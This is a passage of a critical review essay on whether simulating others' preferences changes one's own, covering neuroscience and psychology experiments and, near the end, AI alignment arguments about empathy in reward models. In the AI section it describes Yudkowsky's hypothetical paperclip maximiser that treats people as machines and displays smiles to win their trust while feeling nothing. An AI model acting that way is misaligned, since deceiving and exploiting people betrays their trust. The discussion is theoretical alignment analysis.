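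Garvert and colleagues applied this method to 27 people who had learned one partner's preferences before the scan and learned a new partner's during it. Between choices, participants rated how happy an offer would make them or one of the partners. If people first use their own values to represent the new partner's and then form a separate representation, suppression between self and new partner should fade as they learn. Suppression should instead grow if a single code represents everyone's values and people's own values move towards the new partner's.

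Suppression between self and the new partner grew in the medial prefrontal cortex, relative to suppression between self and the familiar partner. No other region passed the statistical correction for searching the whole brain. People with larger increases also shifted their own preferences further towards the new partner's (r = 0.54, p = 0.007).

The experimenters also looked for a learning signal that might drive the change. They estimated how surprising each of the partner's choices would be to someone with the participant's own preferences. In the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps people learn from rewards, activity related to this surprise correlated with the shift (r = 0.50) and with the growth in suppression (r = 0.41). The experimenters suggest that the cortex contains many units that discount at different rates, and that each person's preferences correspond to a set of weights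 on those units. A surprising choice by the partner could then alter the weights for several people at once.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this account. With about 25 people, a correlation of 0.54 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 0.8. The striatal activity did not survive correction for multiple comparisons. The growth in suppression did not significantly predict how far people revised their estimate of the familiar partner (r = 0.15), but this correlation was not significantly different from the 0.54 (p = 0.24), so the brain measure may have no special connection with the self. People's estimates of the familiar partner's preferences also moved towards those of the new partner, as if learning about one person had changed their picture of everyone.

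The surprise signal also differs from the shared learning signal that could make Clara's taste follow Frank's. The shared signal would respond when Frank did something Clara did not expect *of him*. Garvert and colleagues found no significant activity anywhere in the brain when they measured surprise this way. They did find a response to disagreement, which might equally prompt someone to reconsider her own choices.

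It is also unclear whether the brain change caused the shift. If Clara became less patient for any reason, the same offers would become worth similar amounts to her and to Frank, and a shared value code would respond to them more similarly. The familiar and new partners' discount rates also lay on opposite sides of the participant's original rate. Participants had already shifted towards the familiar partner in training, so if that shift faded during the scan, it would have looked like a shift towards the new partner. The experiment outside the scanner avoids this problem because it had only one partner.

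### Keeping two people apart

If the brain uses one code for several people's values, it needs another way to track whose values it is computing. Ereira and colleagues (2020) found something similar for beliefs. As Ereira explains in Live Science's *How the brain builds a sense of self*, 40 people in a scanner tried to track both the probable location of a moving object and a partner's belief about where it was. The two players did not always see the same evidence, so their beliefs could differ. The participants' brains showed distinct patterns of activity for their own prediction errors and for those they simulated for their partner.

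The experimenters could make these patterns more distinct or more alike by changing how often the two players saw the same information. When the patterns became more alike, people got worse at telling their own beliefs from the partner's. The experiment concerned beliefs about an object's location rather than anyone's desires, so it doesn't contradict the evidence for a shared value code. But it suggests that the brain can label a simulated learning signal as someone else's, and that the labelling is imperfect, as premise 3 requires.

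Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, compared 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, 17 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 71 with no brain damage. Most participants learned the preferences of two other people, one more impulsive than themselves and one more patient. If people take on others' preferences through the medial prefrontal cortex, damage there should make their own preferences shift less.

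People with medial prefrontal damage instead moved further towards the impulsive person's preferences than healthy people did (p = 0.007), though not towards the patient person's. They also shifted more overall than people with damage elsewhere in the brain (p = 0.026). An analysis of 26 people with medial prefrontal damage linked the greater influence of impulsive people to damage in the upper part of the region. Su and colleagues suggest that this part helps keep self and other distinct, so damage to it blurs the boundary. They also consider whether the damage might distort the brain's response to disagreement.

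The first explanation is close to what a proponent of leaky quarantine would predict. It is also compatible with a shared value code, because the relevant damage lay above the area where suppression had increased in the earlier scans. However, blurring alone does not explain why only the impulsive person had a stronger influence than usual.

### Patience, risk and ambiguity

Thomas, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults*, repeated the delay experiment with 48 people at Oxford and 98 at Royal Holloway. Participants chose for two partners in turn, and for themselves before, between and after. Usually one partner was more patient than the participant and the other more impulsive. Both groups moved towards the patient partner. The Oxford group also moved towards the impulsive one, though only just significantly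 (p = 0.046). The larger Royal Holloway group did not shift significantly towards the impulsive partner (p = 0.32), and its data were about four times as likely if there was no shift as if there was one.

Suzuki and colleagues (2016) found that people's taste for risk shifted in a similar way after they had learned about another agent's choices between gambles. The researchers linked the size of the shift to the coupling between the striatum and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the side of the frontal lobe.

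In *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*, Pan, Mi and colleagues (2026) compared risky gambles, whose odds people knew, with ambiguous ones, whose odds were partly hidden by a grey mask. In the risk experiment, 40 participants chose between a sure sum and a gamble, watched a cautious person and an adventurous person do the same, and sometimes predicted what these people would choose. Participants' own choices shifted towards those of both people, but more towards the cautious person's.

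The table gives the average shift towards the other person in standard deviations. The experimenters measured preferences in different ways, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Experiment | People | Towards the patient or cautious person | Towards the impulsive or adventurous person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, Oxford | 48 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Thomas and colleagues, Royal Holloway | 98 | 0.37 | 0.13 (not significant) |
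| Pan and colleagues, risk | 40 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

Pan and colleagues also examined how the shift grew with the distance between the two people's preferences. For each additional unit of distance, participants moved about 0.45 units further towards the cautious person, but only 0.07 units further towards the adventurous person, which was not distinguishable from zero. In a preregistered replication with 61 new people, the figures were 0.43 and 0.12. In the ambiguity experiment, by contrast, the 56 participants moved towards people who liked ambiguity about as readily as towards those who avoided it, and so did 62 more in the replication.

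The bias towards patience and caution is hard to explain on the leakage account. If running Frank's preferences through Clara's decision-making is enough to change hers, an impatient Frank should change them as much as a patient one. People may instead move more readily towards preferences they consider sensible, which would be what Fisher calls export. They might also want to look sensible to the experimenters. But neither explanation accounts for the shifts that did occur towards impulsive or adventurous people.

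The third study by Thomas and colleagues compared 12 autistic adults with 12 matched people from the Royal Holloway group. The experimenters expected a smaller shift in the autistic adults, because earlier research had suggested that autistic people's brains do not signal surprise at what happens to somebody else. They found no significant difference between the groups. Their power calculation had suggested that four people would be enough to detect a shift, but it did not address how many were needed to detect a difference between groups. The autistic participants also learned the partners' preferences about as accurately as the others did, so we can learn little from the comparison about people who find such modelling hard. Scores for autistic traits also did not predict the size of the shift in the two larger groups.

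### Other people's choices as evidence about what to want

People may not know exactly how patient they are. Most have never had to choose between £15 now and £20 in 30 days, and they don't always give the same answer twice. In *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016) propose that people learn about their own tastes, using other people's choices as evidence. On this view, a person's preferences can move towards someone else's without the other person's motives carrying over into their own.

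Their model is Bayesian, meaning that it combines earlier beliefs with new evidence according to the rules of probability. Clara assumes that she and Frank both belong to some group of people whose discount rates vary around an unknown average. His choices tell her something about that average, and the average tells her something about herself. As in the earlier example of combining two estimates, she weights each rate by the inverse of its variance. The variance of her own rate is u², where u is her uncertainty about her own taste. For Frank's rate, it is

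V = 2s² + e²

Here s is how widely she thinks members of the group differ, and e is her remaining uncertainty about Frank. Like u, both are standard deviations on a log scale. The s² counts twice because she and Frank may each differ from the average. The model predicts that she will move further if she is unsure of herself, and less if she thinks Frank could easily be unlike her.

The predicted shift can be quite large. In the experiment that Moutoussis and colleagues ran to test the model, estimates averaged 1.13 for s and about 1.2 for u. If Clara had these values and knew Frank's preferences exactly, she would give his rate a weight of about 0.36. Each partner in the experiment discounted either about ten times or about a tenth as steeply as the participant. If Frank discounted ten times as steeply as Clara, her k would rise from 0.01 to about 0.023, and £20 in 30 days would be worth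 £11.85 to her instead of £15.38.

The experiment involved 738 people aged 14 to 24. The vast majority shifted their preferences towards the partner's without going past them. People who were less certain of their own preferences shifted further, even after allowing for s (partial correlation 0.61), and those with a larger s shifted less (−0.56). Older participants shifted slightly less, apparently because they were surer of their preferences.

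These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the experimenters estimated u and s from all of a person's choices, including those made after meeting the partner. Someone who shifted a long way would tend to get a small s for that reason alone. Two-thirds of the partners also had rates on the same side of the participant's rate as the expected population average. Anyone whose first score was extreme by chance would tend to score closer to the average the second time, and this would usually look like movement towards the partner.

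Moutoussis and colleagues rely on Garvert's control experiments to rule out simpler explanations. The sorting task is evidence against the idea that people merely repeat practised answers, but not against the Bayesian account. That account also predicts no shift, because a line on a graph is not evidence about anybody's taste.

The computer partner is a better test. A program does not belong to any group of people like Clara, so she should learn very little about her own discount rate from the program's. Yet people shifted towards it. A Bayesian could reply that people often treat computers socially, or that Clara might assume a programmer had chosen a sensible rate. Thomas and colleagues asked 87 of their Royal Holloway participants afterwards whether they had believed the partners were real. Only 40 per cent had, and believers and doubters did not differ significantly in how far they shifted.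 This too counts against the Bayesian account, but only slightly, because the data were about two and a half times as likely if belief made no difference as if it did.

The results from people with brain damage are the most serious difficulty for the Bayesian model, in which uncertainty and similarity mainly determine how far people shift. Su and colleagues found that people with damage outside the medial prefrontal cortex were the least certain of their own preferences, but shifted less than those with damage inside it. People with medial prefrontal damage were no less certain than healthy people, but moved further towards impulsive partners. How similar people felt to a partner did not predict how far they moved either. The damage may have changed how these people combined evidence, so the finding does not rule out the model for everyone else.

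None of these experiments varied how much participants trusted the partner's judgement about money. Varying that trust would test the Bayesian account better than any of the controls used so far.

### Wanting what someone else reaches for

Children in a playground often run after the same toy even when others like it are available. The literary theorist René Girard called this kind of wanting *mimetic desire*. Psychologists treat it as *goal contagion*, in which people take on the goals of those they watch, usually without noticing. It looks like a simple example of the spillover the delay experiments were designed to find.

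In 2012 Lebreton and colleagues found that people who watched videos of everyday objects preferred the ones someone had reached for. Brain areas involved in mirroring influenced the areas that represent value. Ticini, Urgesi and Kotz (2017), in *Modulating Mimetic Preference with Theta Burst Stimulation of the Inferior Parietal Cortex*, tested whether one of the mirroring areas helps cause this preference. They applied magnetic pulses for 40 seconds to the left inferior parietal lobule, which helps represent the goals of other people's actions. Such pulses usually dampen activity for at least 45 minutes. Twelve volunteers rated objects from the videos from 0 to 10, once after stimulation and once without it.

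Without stimulation, tools such as pens and combs scored 0.44 points higher if someone had reached for them. Ticini and colleagues predicted that stimulation would reduce this advantage, but it rose to 0.68 points. Other objects, such as food and toys, showed no significant change. They suggest that the pulses may have excited the area, or that other areas may have compensated. They did not stimulate a second site, so pulses elsewhere might have had the same effect. An unpredicted result for one kind of object in 12 people is weak evidence about what causes mimetic desire.

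The basic preference is better established, but it can be small. In Kafkas, Rowland and colleagues' *Grasp and remember* (2024), 74 students rated objects 48 out of 100 on average if they had seen a hand grasp them, and 45.7 if the objects had lain still (p = 0.047). About half the students saw a human hand and the rest saw a robotic one. According to the abstract, human actions enhanced preference more than robotic ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27).

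Watching someone reach for an object is much simpler than modelling his values, because the movement reveals little beyond his immediate goal, as with Frank's hand on the glass. An observer might like a comb more because the grasp drew her attention to it, or because his interest suggested it was worth having. Movement alone is unlikely to explain this, since the videos that Lebreton and Ticini used also included objects moved by wind or gravity. Even so, she need not have worked out anything about his preferences. In the delay experiments, by contrast, people had to learn how a partner traded money against time, and their own choices then changed across many offers.

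### What changed, and for how long

The delay and risk experiments support premise 6, that the effect reaches motives, much better than the cases of actors and gamers do, because people changed what they chose, not only how they described themselves. Moutoussis and colleagues told participants that they would receive the reward from one of the choices they made for themselves, after the stated delay, and that there were no right or wrong answers. A participant whose choices shifted towards the partner's could therefore receive a reward she would not have chosen earlier.

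However, people's choices can change without their preferences changing. *Characterization of the Core Determinants of Social Influence* (Lee and Chung, 2022) distinguishes people who come to share others' preferences from people who temporarily value an option more because others have just chosen it. In experiments by Chung and colleagues, participants briefly saw other people's choices before making their own, and this temporary increase in value explained their behaviour better than a change in their taste for risk. It is a less likely explanation for the delay experiments, where people's choices for themselves followed a new discount rate even though they didn't have a partner's answer to copy each time. But participants could have been using the partner's rate as a convenient rule for a tedious task, without becoming any less willing to wait for something they cared about.

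The same experiments support premise 4 in so far as they show influence from other to self, sometimes without influence in the other direction. They don't establish that a failure of quarantine caused this influence. Participants rarely seem to have lost track of whose choice they were making. In their replication, Pan and colleagues asked people after each block whether they had been choosing, observing or predicting, and more than 99 per cent of the answers were correct. If a simulated preference leaked, it must have changed the values people used for themselves without confusing them about whose choice it was.

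People who model the other person more accurately should also show more leakage, since they simulate more of what could leak. Pan and colleagues found no such relationship, and Thomas and colleagues found it in only one of four comparisons. Accuracy was high in most of these tasks, which makes a relationship harder to detect. But for now, the case for premise 4 rests largely on a contrast between choosing for a partner and sorting dots.

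Premise 5, that the effect outlasts the simulation, has the weakest support of the three. In the experiments by Garvert and Moutoussis, people's final choices for themselves alternated with choices for the partner, so they had little time to forget the partner's preferences. Thomas and colleagues found a shift in an uninterrupted run of 30 or 50 choices, which shows that the effect can last for at least part of a session, but none of these experiments shows that it would last until the next day.

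There is some reason to think that the shift usually wouldn't last. Studies that Garvert and colleagues cite found that people's discount rates were fairly stable over three months and even a year. During that time they must have worked out what many other people wanted. If making a few dozen choices on a stranger's behalf could permanently move a person's discount rate a third of the way towards the stranger's, such stability would be surprising, unless the effects of patient and impatient people happened to cancel out.

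## Experiments on imagining another person and then describing oneself

*Simulating Other People Changes the Self* (Meyer, Zhao and Tamir, 2019) reports eight studies in which people rated themselves, imagined someone else and then rated themselves again. Unlike the delay experiments, this line of research measures how people describe themselves rather than what they choose, and it includes follow-ups after one and two days.

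### A friend, the average American and a skyscraper

In the first study, 185 people recalled 42 events from their own lives, half of them pleasant (such as receiving good news) and half unpleasant, and rated how they had felt at the time. They answered by clicking on an unnumbered line that ran from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". The lack of numbers made it hard to remember an answer and repeat it. They then named a friend who resembled them in personality, tastes and values. They judged how this friend would feel in 14 of the events and how the average American would feel in another 14, and skipped the rest. Finally, they recalled and rated all 42 of their own events again.

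For each event, Meyer and colleagues calculated the distance between a participant's rating of her own memory and her rating for the other person. The average distance fell from 11.34 points to 9.34 for the friend and from 22.89 to 21.97 for the average American, and the fall was significantly larger for the friend (p = 0.002). Across both, the distance fell by about 0.51 standard deviations (p < 0.0001), on the same measure as the shifts in the delay experiments.

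Two further studies used traits instead of memories. In one, people rated how well words such as "charming" and "unreliable" described themselves, a friend and Walter Cronkite, a former television newsreader. The other used physical traits, such as cleanliness and symmetry, with the Empire State Building as the comparison for the friend. The last of the eight studies tested whether people come to describe themselves as more like those they imagine because they want to feel connected to them. Participants imagined two people unlike themselves, one they liked and one they disliked.

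The table gives the average movement towards each target, in points on the rating scale.

| What people rated | People | Towards the closer target | Towards the more distant target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories | 185 | 2.00 (friend) | 0.92 (average American) |
| Personality traits | 180 | 1.93 (friend) | 1.12 (Walter Cronkite) |
| Physical traits | 201 | 2.21 (friend) | 0.94 (Empire State Building) |
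| Memories | 401 | 1.71 (liked person) | 0.94 (disliked person) |

People's self-ratings moved about as far towards their ratings of a skyscraper as towards those of the average American or somebody they disliked. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the design may have kept people's self-knowledge unusually active while they rated the building. But nobody works out what a building feels, so perhaps about a point of the movement comes from the procedure and would occur whatever people rated between the two self-ratings. That would leave roughly one more point for simulation to explain when people rate a friend.

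The results for items that people rated only for themselves are consistent with this. In the first study, ratings of these memories changed by 2.97 points in either direction, compared with 2.90 for memories paired with the average American and 4.00 for those paired with the friend. Self-ratings on traits paired with Cronkite changed less than those on traits paired with nobody. Meyer and colleagues left such items out of their later studies.

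The larger shift towards liked people is also hard to interpret, because it could come from liking, similarity or both. The experimenters had asked for two people unlike the participant, but participants rated their similarity to the liked person at 54 out of 100 and to the disliked person at only 16.

### Memories that change while in use

Meyer and colleagues explain the shift by proposing that memories can change while people are retrieving them. To judge how Frank would take a romantic rejection, Clara recalls how embarrassed she was by her own, while bearing in mind that Frank is thick-skinned. Some of what she is thinking about Frank may become part of her memory, so that she later remembers having been a little less embarrassed. They call this *simulation-induced malleability*.

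The model for this explanation is the *misinformation effect*, in which people's memories of an event come to include false information they encounter later. In a typical experiment, people watch a video of a car driving through a red light and then come across a statement that the light was yellow, and many later remember a yellow light. Some researchers think that retrieving a memory makes it unstable, so that the brain has to store it again and may store new material with it, a process called reconsolidation. Meyer and colleagues don't claim to have shown reconsolidation, because Clara recalls her own rejection and thinks about Frank's at almost the same moment, which makes the two steps hard to separate in an experiment.

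Some evidence suggested that imagining another person would not change how people describe themselves. People store information about themselves more deeply than other information, and find associations with themselves harder to unlearn than associations with friends. Even patients with severe memory loss can often describe their own personalities accurately.

On this explanation, Clara acquires information about Frank and mixes it up with information about herself; no pretend state of his has escaped quarantine. This could happen to someone who never ran her decision-making off-line.

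If simulation alters memories, the change should last. Meyer and colleagues found smaller shifts after about 24 hours, of 0.20 standard deviations among 136 people and 0.23 among 256. The published averages for the 256 imply a shift in the opposite direction, presumably because somebody transposed them. Rubin-McGregor, Zhao and Tamir (2021), in *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge*, repeated the memory experiment with separate groups at three intervals. Self-ratings were 1.72 points nearer to the other person's immediately afterwards, 0.65 after a day and 0.30 after two days (p = 0.038).

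Rubin-McGregor and colleagues take the two-day result as evidence against a simpler explanation, that imagining a friend only affects which side of oneself comes to mind. A woman may think of herself as more professional at the office than at home, but her idea of herself changes back when she leaves. A shift like this should disappear within two days of ordinary life. Most of the measured shift had disappeared by then, and neither the friend nor the average American produced a significant effect when analysed separately. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that false memories, by contrast, can grow stronger with time. The results support a small change that outlasts the simulation, but give little reason to expect one that lasts for weeks.

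The change also spreads to related ideas. When people rated a friend on "compassionate", their ratings of themselves on "kind" moved towards their rating of the friend by about as much as when both ratings used the same word (1.47 points against 1.51). Among 172 people who spoke English and Spanish, rating a friend as *hermoso* affected their ratings of themselves as "beautiful". People therefore seem to be revising a network of beliefs in which kindness and compassion are closely linked, rather than merely repeating a response to a particular word.

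Meyer and colleagues found a similar effect in what people wrote. They asked 177 people to describe four memories, such as a time they felt rejected, then to describe a friend or the average American in the same situations, and then to describe their own memories again. A computer program rated how closely the paragraphs matched in meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is the closest match. The similarity between people's descriptions of themselves and of the other person rose from 0.16 to 0.18. Someone who has just written a paragraph about a friend's rejection may well reuse some of its phrases, so the rise needn't reflect any change in the memories.

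### Anchors, random error and obliging participants

Ratings can move towards an earlier number because people use it as a starting point, which psychologists call *anchoring*. To test this, Meyer and colleagues had 168 people read about a stranger and consider 28 events. For half of the events, participants judged how the stranger would feel. For the rest, they clicked on a mark that they believed showed the stranger's answer. Participants' ratings of their own memories moved 1.55 points towards the stranger's when they had made the judgement themselves, but 1.07 points *away* when they had copied it. Meyer and colleagues concluded that an anchor alone does not produce the shift towards the stranger and that people have to simulate the stranger.

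The earlier research that inspired this test found that people treat anchors they think of themselves differently from anchors that others give them. An experiment in which copied answers have no effect therefore doesn't rule out an effect from answers people come up with themselves.

The movement away from the stranger may also be an artefact. The experimenters placed each mark a chosen distance above or below the participant's own first rating. Suppose a mark was 2 points above it, and her second rating was equally likely to be 5 points higher or lower than her first. Her new distance from the mark would be 3 or 7, an average of 5, up from 2, even though nothing had influenced her. Random changes can only increase the average distance or leave it the same, so the design itself produced some of the contrast between judging and copying.

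*Regression to the mean*, the tendency of ratings that were extreme by chance to be less extreme the next time, has misled researchers on a similar question. In *A Replication Attempt of Personality Change Through Randomized Peer Groups*, people seemed to become more like the other members of their group on all Big Five personality traits, but further checks traced this to regression to the mean.

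The danger is smaller here because the experimenters did not select extreme ratings. If Clara's first rating was too far from her friend's by chance, her second will probably be nearer, but if it was too close by chance, her second will probably be farther away. Over many items these changes should cancel out, unless the second ratings are less erratic than the first, as they might be once people have got used to the scale. The average distance would then shrink even if nobody had been influenced.

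The best evidence that people did not simply drift towards the middle of the scale comes from a control condition that Rubin-McGregor and colleagues ran with 199 people. Self-ratings on traits such as "funny" moved 1.33 points towards people's ratings of a friend on a similar trait such as "amusing", but only 0.03 points towards their ratings of the friend on an unrelated physical trait such as "clean-shaven". Drift towards the middle should have brought self-ratings closer to both. The control isn't perfect, because the unrelated ratings were much further apart to begin with, and a reduction in random error shows up less at larger distances. A stronger control would have people rate the friend on some extra traits only after their second self-ratings, because any convergence on those traits could not be the result of simulating the friend.

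Participants may also have tried to give the answers they thought the experimenters wanted, but this is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Few people would think the experimenters wanted them to resemble a skyscraper or somebody they dislike, and a wish to look consistent would have kept their ratings where they were. Trying to please the experimenters more plausibly explains the extra point towards friends, since a participant who has just named a friend as similar to her may want her later answers to match.

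### Whether knowledge of oneself has to be active

Meyer and colleagues assumed that people draw on more knowledge of themselves when they imagine someone similar, but they did not measure this. Schneider, Rubin-McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Requires Activation of Self-Knowledge to Change Self-Concept*, tested this mechanism in four studies that indirectly varied how much self-knowledge was activated. In two of them, self-ratings changed more after people simulated similar others. In the third, the changes spread to traits related in meaning to the simulated ones. In the fourth, self-ratings changed less in older adults than in younger ones, as expected if older adults are less likely to draw on self-knowledge when they simulate others.

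This evidence doesn't fully support the article's title. More activation went with more change, but that doesn't show that change would stop without it, and each comparison has other possible explanations. People usually know and like similar others better, which could explain the effect of similarity. Kim (2026) reports in *Effects of Sensory and Emotional Focus on Vividness and Memory* that older adults are generally less susceptible to the memory biases that simulation causes, so their smaller change may have more to do with memory than with how they think about others. The effect of similarity isn't reliable either. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues found no difference between a similar friend and the average American in any of their three experiments that included both.

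A more direct test would vary how people imagine the same kind of person. Ames, Jenkins and colleagues (2008), in *Taking Another Person's Perspective Increases Self-Referential Neural Processing*, had 14 people write about how two strangers would experience a common event, such as meeting a friend for lunch. They wrote about one in the first person, as if they were that stranger, and about the other from the outside. When they later judged the two strangers' preferences in a scanner, a part of the medial prefrontal cortex that responds to thoughts about oneself was more active for the stranger they had written about in the first person. If Schneider and colleagues are right, writing in the first person should also change people's self-ratings more than writing from the outside.

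If the amount of self-knowledge that came to mind affected how much Clara changed, that would count against the purest form of theory-theory. On that view, Clara would judge Frank only from general knowledge about thick-skinned people and would have no need to think about herself.

But it would not show that Clara had used her own decision-making to simulate Frank's. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues define simulation as using knowledge of oneself to think about others, which off-line simulation doesn't require. The chess player runs her planning on her opponent's goals without first recalling what sort of player she is. A theory-theorist can also say that Clara reasons from her own case to Frank's because she has more information about herself than about anyone else. Carruthers (1996), in *Simulation and Self-knowledge*, allows that people may sometimes attribute beliefs and desires by simulating,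 but denies that simulation is the basis of their knowledge of minds. Schneider and colleagues' result would fit his view as well as Goldman's. It supports the claim that people use themselves to understand others, but it doesn't establish premise 1 of the argument for spillover, which is that they reuse the machinery that makes their own decisions.

### From self-description to motive

Participants in these studies reported how charming or unreliable they were and how good it had felt to receive an award, but they never had to choose anything. The memory ratings come closest to measuring motives, since someone who remembers enjoying an award more might try harder to win the next one. But that rating could shift by two points out of 100 without changing how hard the person tries.

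A person's motive can also change while their description of themselves stays the same. For example, Clara's k might rise, as people's did in the delay experiments, while she still described herself as patient.

Gilead and colleagues (2016) report in *Self-regulation via neural simulation* that when people took someone else's perspective on an event, behavioural and neural signs of their own distress came to resemble what they supposed the other person would feel. This is more than a change in self-description, but it happened during the simulation, and what people feel while imagining another person may not affect what they want afterwards.

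Meyer and colleagues suggest how a changed self-description might change behaviour. People who imagine themselves voting are more likely to vote, perhaps because they come to see themselves as the kind of person who votes. But Clara imagines Frank, not herself, and the two kinds of imagining may work differently. *Effect of situation similarity on younger and older adults' episodic simulation* (2023) found that imagining oneself helping somebody made older people more willing to help, with no sign of the age difference that Schneider and colleagues found in self-ratings. Meyer and colleagues also cite research in which imagining an experience partly satisfied the desire for it, so imagining does not always strengthen a motive.

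Virtual reality research offers better evidence that a new idea of oneself can affect behaviour. *Exercising With Embodied Young Avatars* describes a meta-analysis of 46 experiments in which people tended to behave in ways that matched their avatars, with small to medium effects. In one study, people who had controlled taller avatars later bargained more aggressively face to face. The usual explanation is that people infer their own traits from the avatar's, though some researchers attribute the effect to priming. Someone who controls an avatar also acts as that character, so she is more like an actor than like Clara predicting Frank.

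To find out whether a changed self-description changes a motive, an experimenter would have to measure both. Clara could rate her own patience and choose repeatedly between real sums of money, then do both tasks again after imagining how patient Frank is. If her ratings changed but her choices didn't, premise 6 would fail in her case. If both changed, the experimenter could show her a record of her earlier choices to remind her how often she had been willing to wait. If her self-rating and her choices then both recovered, she had probably been choosing to suit her idea of herself. If she rated herself as patient again but still took the £15, that would be much better evidence that her impatience itself had changed.

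## What shared circuits would imply for an artificial agent

Experimenters can't measure Clara's k directly, so they have to estimate it from her choices. An artificial neural network is easier to examine. It consists of many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. An engineer can compare the weights before and after the network learns to predict Frank to see whether the ones that produce its own choices have changed.

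AI researchers have disagreed for years about how modelling people would affect an artificial agent. The dispute is mostly about sympathy, meaning whether a powerful AI that understood people would also care about them, and only occasionally about spillover.

### Modelling people without feeling anything

In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, starts from something very like simulation theory. He thinks brains are so complicated that nobody could work out a theory of them from scratch in a lifetime, and that people can predict each other only because each has a similar brain that they can make behave like the other person's. He calls this empathy. By sympathy he means something further, such as wincing when another person winces, so that the other person's state acts as a reward or punishment. He suggests that evolution added sympathy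 to benefit relatives and then allies, and that this was a short step because the brain already had machinery for mirroring others.

Yudkowsky argues that a computer program could build a separate model of a human mind, perhaps running on different algorithms, and avoid the "risk and mess" of mixing that mind's states with its own. A person in a dark room can't use her visual cortex for hearing until the lights come back on, but a program can move computing power between tasks at once. His example is an *expected-utility maximiser*, an agent that gives every outcome a number and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average. If the number is a count of paperclips, the agent will treat people as machines and learn which actions make them helpful. It might display a smile to win their trust, but it would feel nothing when they smiled back.

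This is the spare mechanism that Heal imagined for predicting other people, except that a computer can easily have one. The main reason to think that humans use a single mechanism was that it avoids duplication, which matters much less for a program that can copy itself. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what a designer, or an agent able to redesign itself, would choose. When a network acquires its abilities through training, nobody chooses which weights it uses to predict people. Training may well use the same weights for predicting people and for making the network's own decisions if that reduces errors faster.

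Even an ideal reasoner might use a model of itself to predict others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. Standard theory treats such an agent as separate from the world it predicts. In the new framework, agents also predict their own actions, which lets them reason about others running similar algorithms and cooperate in ways that standard agents could not. Such an agent can use itself as evidence about others without its goals changing.

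### How a reward model might generalise to other people

Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, agrees that a perfect maximiser would have no empathy, but doubts that brains, or the AI systems people are likely to build, work that way. A perfect maximiser can look up the value of any outcome, whereas a brain has only a few basic rewards, such as food and relief from pain, and there are too many possible situations for it to experience the reward in each. It therefore has to learn a *reward model*, which uses the brain's internal description of a situation to predict how rewarding it will be, even if the situation is new.

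Clara's description of herself eating chocolate shares many features with her description of Frank eating it. If her reward model has learned that these features go with reward, it may predict some reward when she watches Frank eat. Millidge considers this a natural mistake and thinks empathy begins with it. To rule it out completely, the brain would need separate concepts of eating for oneself and for others, and likewise for every other activity and feeling. He estimates that this would take at least twice as much storage and data.

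If he is right, people should feel more empathy for those who resemble them, and empathy should come in degrees. He also suggests that empathy may grow with the size of the model, although a larger model could also draw finer distinctions. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025) offers some support for the argument from efficiency. In a simple game about a frog and a toad, small networks developed shared representations of self and other when their capacity suited the task. A network with spare capacity can memorise each situation separately, so it has less need for shared representations. This makes it doubtful that larger models would have more empathy. Wyrick also designed the game to promote cooperation, so the networks' helpfulness may not have come from the shared representations.

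Millidge expects any system that learns to predict its surroundings well to end up modelling minds, because this improves its predictions so much. On his account, mindreading provides no motive. AIXI would understand people perfectly and use that understanding only to exploit them.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, found the same separation in small simulated agents. One agent could fetch food and either eat it or carry it to a trapped partner. It learned to infer its own energy level from its outward expressions, then applied the same decoder to its partner's expressions, much as simulation theory proposes. Decoding the partner's need did not by itself make the agent share. Pairs lasted about 342 time steps on average when the agent only observed the decoded need, but about 2,812 when the partner's need also counted, at half weight, towards the agent's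 own. The experiment shows that reading a need does not by itself create a motive to meet it. However, the agent received its own energy and its partner's as separate inputs, and a fixed formula calculated its reward, so the experiment does not test what happens when a learned reward model represents the two needs alike.

### Tofu and feta

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces social instincts, objected that further learning would remove the mistake Millidge describes. When Clara's reward model predicts a reward because Frank is eating chocolate, she tastes nothing, so the prediction is wrong. Training on these errors would lead the model to distinguish Frank eating chocolate from Clara eating it. Yet adults still have empathy, so Byrnes thinks that something else must sustain it.

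Byrnes later made the point with tofu and feta. A child who loves tofu might expect to like feta the first time she sees it, since the two look similar, but one bite corrects her, and liking tofu doesn't make adults like feta. He argues that "I am eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed is eating tofu" are just as easy to tell apart, and have equally different consequences for the person judging them.

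On Byrnes's view, a learner tracks why something was good as well as whether it was. Someone who enjoys the feeling of a fork sliding into tofu has reason to expect the same pleasure from feta, but if she only likes how tofu tastes, the similar movement of the fork gives her no reason to want feta. Similarly, she dislikes being punched because it hurts, and it doesn't hurt her when somebody punches Ahmed. Byrnes concludes that human sympathy depends on dedicated drives. He guesses that the brain detects when a thought simulates somebody else's feelings, and then withholds the error signal or uses the information in some other way.

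Millidge accepted much of this, agreeing that strong training against the effect would probably remove it and pointing out that people become less sensitive to feelings they see often. But he thinks evolution, or an AI's designers, can still build on the original signal. For instance, the brain could turn the signal into shared pleasure when the other person is a friend, or into pleasure at their misfortune when they are an enemy.

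Byrnes's argument is convincing for mistakes that a learner has many chances to correct. People keep learning all their lives, but developers often fix a network's weights after training. If training never exposed a mistake, the network would keep it. Byrnes accepts that some human reactions resist correction. Expecting to feel disgust can cause disgust, which seems to confirm the expectation, so an aversion to a food can last for decades without good reason. He denies that the brain's main motivational system works like this, because expecting pleasure does not produce the pleasure that would confirm it.

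### Simulation as a source of feeling

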